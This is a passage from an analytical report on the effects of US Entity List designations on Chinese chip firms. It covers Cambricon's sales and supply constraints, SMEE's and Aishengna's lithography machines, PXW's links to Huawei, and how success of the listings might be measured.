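That leaves about 90.5 billion yuan for the nine quarters after September 2026, an average of about 10 billion a quarter. Revenue in the latest quarter was 3.53 billion. Steady growth of about 20% a quarter would be enough, with sales reaching about 19 billion in the final quarter of 2028. Revenue grew by 7.8% in the second quarter of 2026 and 13.5% in the third. If it kept growing at 13.5% a quarter, the three-year total would be about 73 billion.

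Cambricon's sales would have to slightly more than double every year, which is close to the current rate but would get harder to sustain as the company grows. At 2025 revenue per chip, it would have to sell about 1.6 million chips to bring in the missing 90.5 billion yuan. All Chinese AI-chip makers together delivered 1.65 million in 2025, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC that Peddie cites.

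Cambricon also seems to be behind on a nearer goal. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company aimed to ship half a million accelerators that year. At 55,000 yuan each, nine months of sales amount to only about 170,000 chips. The estimate would be higher if cheap models made up more of the sales, and lower if new models cost more.

Cambricon's balance sheet suggests it is preparing for far higher output. Li Jia's *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (李, 2026) reported that between the start of 2026 and the end of September, inventory rose from 4.94 billion yuan to 11.67 billion, and prepayments to suppliers from 0.75 billion to 3.04 billion. Bills owed to suppliers rose from 0.35 billion to 4.97 billion. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) took this as a sign that the company was reserving manufacturing capacity on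 a large scale.

If the gross margin is still about 55%, the inventory would equal the cost of about seven quarters of sales at the latest rate. A buildup of finished chips would mean weak demand, while a buildup of wafers and memory would mean Cambricon expects to make many more chips or is waiting for a missing part. In 2025 the increase was mostly raw materials, and the number of finished chips in stock barely changed. The quarterly figures for 2026 don't give this breakdown.

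There are some signs of softer demand, however. Customers' advance payments fell from 188 million yuan in June to 141 million in September, whereas buyers desperate for scarce chips might be expected to pay more up front. Unpaid customer bills more than quadrupled over the same three months, to 938 million yuan.

On balance, supply still looks like the tighter limit. Cambricon has kept its margins and has not cut prices, and ByteDance's reported order alone exceeds Cambricon's total 2025 sales. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026) reports that *Caixin* cited both supply constraints and domestic competition when growth slowed in the second quarter of 2026.

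SMIC probably has enough total capacity to supply Cambricon. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that capacity at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If a wafer holds 70 large processors and one in five works, half a million accelerators a year would take about 3,000 wafers a month, or 6,000 if each needs two processors. Cambricon is more likely to be limited by its place in the queue, since Huawei's AI chips could take up to 20,000 wafers a month, and by the supply of HBM. By 2028, when Cambricon would need to sell several times as much, demand could become the limit instead, especially if Chinese buyers can choose freely between Huawei, Nvidia and a growing number of smaller rivals.

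### Hygon and MetaX

If the listing strongly affected Cambricon's growth, a comparison with other Chinese AI-chip designers might show it. The revenue figures below cover January to September 2026, and those for MetaX are the company's forecast.

| Company | Entity List status | Revenue (bn yuan) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | Listed June 2019 | 14.96 | 58% |
| Cambricon | Listed December 2022 | 9.53 | 107% |
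| MetaX | No known listing | 2.54–3.11 | 106–151% |

Growth among these companies follows size more closely than legal status. Hygon's revenue in the same months of 2025 was about 9.5 billion yuan, compared with 4.6 billion for Cambricon and 1.2 billion for MetaX. Hygon added the most revenue in absolute terms, although it has been on the list longest and has carried Footnote 4 since October 2022. Moore Threads, which BIS listed with the same footnote in October 2023, increased its revenue by 147% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

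A listing doesn't prevent rapid growth, but the comparison can't show how fast Cambricon would have grown without one. The companies sell different things, and Hygon earns much of its revenue from general-purpose processors. All of them benefit from the same AI boom and the same preference for Chinese suppliers. US controls also affect MetaX, because the rules on advanced chips limit what foreign foundries can make for any Chinese designer. The companies may also affect one another's results, since a designer that loses access to TSMC takes up capacity in China that another could have used.

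### Protected market, limited supply

Many in the Chinese chip industry think US controls created Cambricon's market. TrendForce, citing the Chinese business press, writes that the restrictions on Nvidia opened unprecedented opportunities for domestic chipmakers. Cambricon's sales support this, since nearly all its revenue comes from China and it earned only 67,000 yuan abroad in 2025. The low yield and the shortage of HBM support the opposite view, that US controls still hold the company back.

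US restrictions on Nvidia's chips, which Beijing reinforced through its own procurement, gave Cambricon customers, while separate restrictions on foundries, chipmaking tools and memory limit how many chips it can deliver and how good they are. Of these measures, only Footnote 4 is part of Cambricon's listing.

The footnote probably hurt Cambricon most in 2023 and 2024, when it had to adapt its products to a less advanced process while unlisted Chinese designers could still order chips below the October 2022 thresholds from TSMC. In January 2025 BIS tightened the rules for foundries, which made it harder for unlisted designers to order from TSMC too. By then Cambricon had a chip in volume production, apparently at SMIC, just as Chinese demand took off. Cambricon may have lost two years of sales because it had to move early, and then gained a head start over designers that moved later.

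## Shanghai Micro Electronics, PXW and the other listed bodies

YMTC and Cambricon have published detailed accounts. The evidence on SMEE and PXW comes mostly from trade-show statements, unnamed sources and one congressional investigation. BIS gave only a few lines of reasons for listing the military bodies.

### What SMEE makes

A lithography machine shines light through a mask that carries a circuit pattern, and a lens shrinks the pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. A finished chip needs dozens of patterned layers, which must line up to within a few nanometers. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. SMEE's simpler production machines use "i-line" ultraviolet light at 365 nanometers. Others use deep ultraviolet (DUV) lasers named after the gases in them: krypton fluoride (KrF, 248 nanometers) and argon fluoride (ArF, 193 nanometers). Immersion machines also use ArF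 light but put water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns than "dry" machines can.

SMEE was founded in 2002. According to *'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부* (배, 2026), it is in effect the only Chinese company developing commercial lithography machines. The world leader, ASML of the Netherlands, buys many of the parts that are hardest to make from other companies. 배 mentions light sources from Cymer in the United States, and optics from Zeiss and lasers from TRUMPF, both in Germany.

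SMEE might want American light sources, sensors, control electronics or design software, and the listing requires a license for all of them. Like YMTC, it can still buy German or Japanese parts with little American content. The listing partly duplicated the October 2022 controls, which already required a license for many American items that a supplier knew would go into Chinese chipmaking tools.

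### Announced machines and working machines

In December 2023 Zhangjiang Group, a state-backed investor in SMEE, posted on WeChat that SMEE had developed a machine for 28-nanometer chips. It soon deleted the text, according to TrendForce's *Reports of SMEE Successfully Developing 28nm Lithography Machine* (2023). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough* treated the post as an announcement by SMEE, but said nobody knew when SMEE could mass-produce the machine.

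In March 2026, SMEE showed its SSA800 immersion series at a Shanghai trade show. 배 describes it as still under development for 28-nanometer production. The most advanced machine SMEE ships is the SSA600, a dry ArF model for much coarser 90-nanometer chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*.

The clearest record of a sale is a government procurement notice from December 2025. SMEE won a contract for one machine at about 110 million yuan ($15.5 million), as TMTPost reported in *Shanghai Micro Electronics Wins Lithography Machine Contract* (2025). A machine bought through government procurement is more likely to be for a public laboratory than a commercial fab.

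SMEE made its strongest claims in November 2026, when it exhibited cutaway models of two dry machines, the i-line SSB800 and the KrF SSC800. (The similarly named SSA800 is the immersion machine.) The Russian state agency Sputnik carried the company's statement in *中国新一代光刻机模型亮相第九届中国进博会* (2026). SMEE said, without naming customers, that several machines had long been running on the production lines of leading Chinese logic and memory makers, had processed more than ten million wafers and were available over 92% of the time. It said image quality matched that of leading foreign machines, but that it was still catching up on speed and the alignment of layers.

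Four machines could expose ten million wafers in about two years, assuming each processes 150 wafers an hour with 92% availability, or about 1.2 million wafers a year. The total would represent much more work if SMEE counts each wafer only once, however many times it passes through a machine.

SMEE also claimed that more than 90% of the key parts in these machines were Chinese, a figure repeated in DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). In March, City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) had called SMEE's technology 100% in-house. SMEE staff told the news service that the systems were in mass production and that sales were growing at double-digit rates. The two percentages may measure different things, but the later figure, more than 90%, allows for some imported key parts.

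| Type of machine | SMEE model | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| i-line, dry | SSB800 | SMEE says it is in volume production |
| KrF, dry | SSC800 | SMEE says it is in volume production |
| ArF, dry | SSA600 | Shipping, for 90-nanometer chips |
| ArF, immersion | SSA800 | Shown in public, reportedly still in development |

SMEE was also competing with ASML for Chinese customers. Figures in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a House Select Committee on the CCP investigation based on data from the five largest chipmaking-tool companies, show that 36% of the dry lithography machines ASML sold in 2022 went to China, rising to 64% in 2024. SMEE's listing doesn't stop Chinese fabs from buying from ASML. A fab that could get a proven Dutch machine had little reason to risk production on a new Chinese one, so slow adoption of SMEE's machines would not by itself show that the company lacked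 American parts.

### A new company for immersion machines

Some of the work on immersion lithography has moved outside SMEE. In July 2026 Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion machines. Reuters also reported that Aishengna had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026).

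"Mass-producing" overstates the plan, first reported by The Information, which was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Reuters reported that the machines had yet to be delivered. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five. Either way, the machines still have to be proven in a fab, and Reuters' source said they were far from matching ASML's. Tom's Hardware reported that many critical components still came from Japan.

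Aishengna was founded in August 2023, eight months after BIS listed SMEE. *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) reports that people in the industry see it as a way to gather research and staff from sanctioned companies into a new one. The timing fits that view, but China also had an engineering reason to combine its few lithography teams and might have done so without the sanctions.

SMEE is not one of Aishengna's two shareholders, so BIS's suspended rule on affiliates would not extend SMEE's restrictions to Aishengna even if the rule were in force. The controls on American goods for Chinese toolmaking apply whatever the company is called, so they are better suited than SMEE's listing to slowing a project that can move to another legal entity. Japanese components may fall outside both the controls and the listing.

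### PXW and its sister companies

PXW, short for Pengxinwei, had not finished building its fab when BIS listed it. It was founded in 2021 with help from the Shenzhen city government and had already ordered equipment, some of it foreign, according to Light Reading's *Has Huawei found a reliable chip supply channel?*. A former Huawei executive ran the company, and its site was close to Huawei's headquarters. Clarke reported in *Huawei, Shenzhen support creation of local foundry* that PXW planned to start making 28-nanometer chips in 2025 and later move to 14 and 7 nanometers. Both articles drew on Bloomberg.

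These links make Huawei the obvious candidate for the unnamed listed party that BIS feared PXW would supply. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so a friendly foundry could have bought American machines that Huawei couldn't and used them to make Huawei's chips.

Less is known about what happened to the fab. The House committee found that PXW was among the top 30 Chinese customers of two of the five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. It did not name the two toolmakers or break down the purchases by year, so PXW might have made most of them before the listing, or from foreign suppliers afterward. The committee also wrote that PXW and related fabs had used American, Dutch and Japanese tools to build Huawei's chips, but it gave no production figures. There seems to be no public confirmation that PXW met its 2025 target.

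PXW's owner, a Shenzhen state investment company, also owned two other chipmakers, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. In October 2024 the committee's leaders asked the Commerce Department to consider adding both to the Entity List (Li, 2024, *Lawmakers Urge US Commerce Department to Block Huawei Suppliers' Access*). BIS listed them that December, two years after PXW. By then both were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers.

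The committee suspects that purchases moved from listed companies to unlisted substitutes. Its main evidence is the sales record of Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list fell by about $900 million. Its sales to all companies on such lists by February 2025, including those not yet listed at the time of the sales, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion.

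This is suggestive, but the later total may include CXMT, which the Pentagon added to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. CXMT was expanding its own memory business, not standing in for PXW. The ownership and timing of SwaySure and Pengxinxu are better evidence that listing PXW alone left Huawei's suspected suppliers with other ways to buy.

The same investigation shows that listings do restrain American sellers. The three American toolmakers' sales to companies on restricted lists at the time fell 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, even though the lists grew. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to such companies, and Tokyo Electron of Japan sold $1.23 billion. These totals cover many companies, so they can't show how much PXW lost.

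The committee's report also lists the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center among restricted organizations that make advanced chips or work with the military. The committee did not say which description fits the center. BIS had listed the center on the same ground as SMEE, without identifying any of the American items involved.

### The military bodies, UniStrong and Tiandy

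The 28th Institute of China Electronics Technology Group and its affiliates fit BIS's description of AI-chip entities less well than Cambricon does. Affiliate names such as "Information System Group" and "Cybersecurity and Information Technology Research Institute" suggest that they build or study computer systems and are more likely to buy AI chips than to design them. Footnote 4 would still restrict those purchases. BIS did not say which chips they had bought or tried to buy, so the rule provides no baseline for measuring what they lost.

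BIS also cited support for the Chinese air force and navy in its joint explanation for the seven entities linked to hypersonics and missiles. The institute for aircraft composites best fits the reference to missile radomes, but BIS did not say which entities carried out the other activities. A license requirement can cut off new versions of the weapons-modeling software and technical support for it, but not the use of copies already installed.

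The case against UniStrong, a satellite-navigation company, is more specific. BIS classified the electronics UniStrong helped send to Iran under category 7A994, which covers lower-level navigation and aircraft equipment. An American supplier could generally ship such goods to a civilian buyer in China without a license, but sending them on to Iran was already illegal. The listing therefore added a check on the initial sale, when American suppliers can see the buyer's name. It would not prevent a purchase by an unlisted trading company that hid UniStrong's involvement.

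Tiandy's listing restricts its access to American chips and other components for its surveillance cameras, but the company may still be able to buy foreign chips with little American content, and it can still sell cameras to the police in Xinjiang. The license requirement more directly addresses BIS's other accusation, that Tiandy helped Iran's Revolutionary Guard obtain American goods.

### What would count as success

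If the listing was meant to slow SMEE's toolmaking, it worked if the company's machines arrived later or performed worse than they otherwise would have. The SSA800's long development is consistent with that, but immersion lithography is difficult even with every part available. Sales are a poor measure because restrictions on foreign tools can push Chinese fabs toward SMEE while parts shortages hold back its technology. In February 2026 SMEE was 20th in a world ranking reported in China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026), yet its best shipping machine was still a 90-nanometer model. The speed, alignment and reliability of its machines in working fabs would be better evidence, as would Aishengna's results, since some of SMEE's staff now work there.

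The rule's effect on diversion is harder to measure because success means that a transfer did not happen. If PXW bought fewer American machines, the rule might have kept them from Huawei, or a sister company might have bought them instead. Useful evidence would show where the machines went and whose chips they made. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that entity-based measures alone could not keep pace, and called for restrictions on tools across China. PXW's case supports the argument, although wider restrictions would also cost toolmakers sales to fabs with no connection to Huawei.

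For the military bodies and UniStrong, a component worth a few dollars can matter to a missile or drone but barely appear in any company's revenue. Investigators can identify American parts in recovered drones and use their manufacture dates to check whether new ones are still getting through. Finding no American parts would be weaker evidence that the listings worked, because the manufacturer may have switched to equally good foreign ones. Chinese missile programs rarely leave wreckage to examine.

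If the purpose of listing Tiandy was to punish it, the company's sales are the closest measure of success, though they could also fall because of ordinary competition or because customers worry about their own reputations. If the purpose was to reduce abuses in Xinjiang, success would mean a change in how the authorities there watch and detain people. Lower sales wouldn't necessarily show that, since the authorities could replace Tiandy's cameras with another company's.
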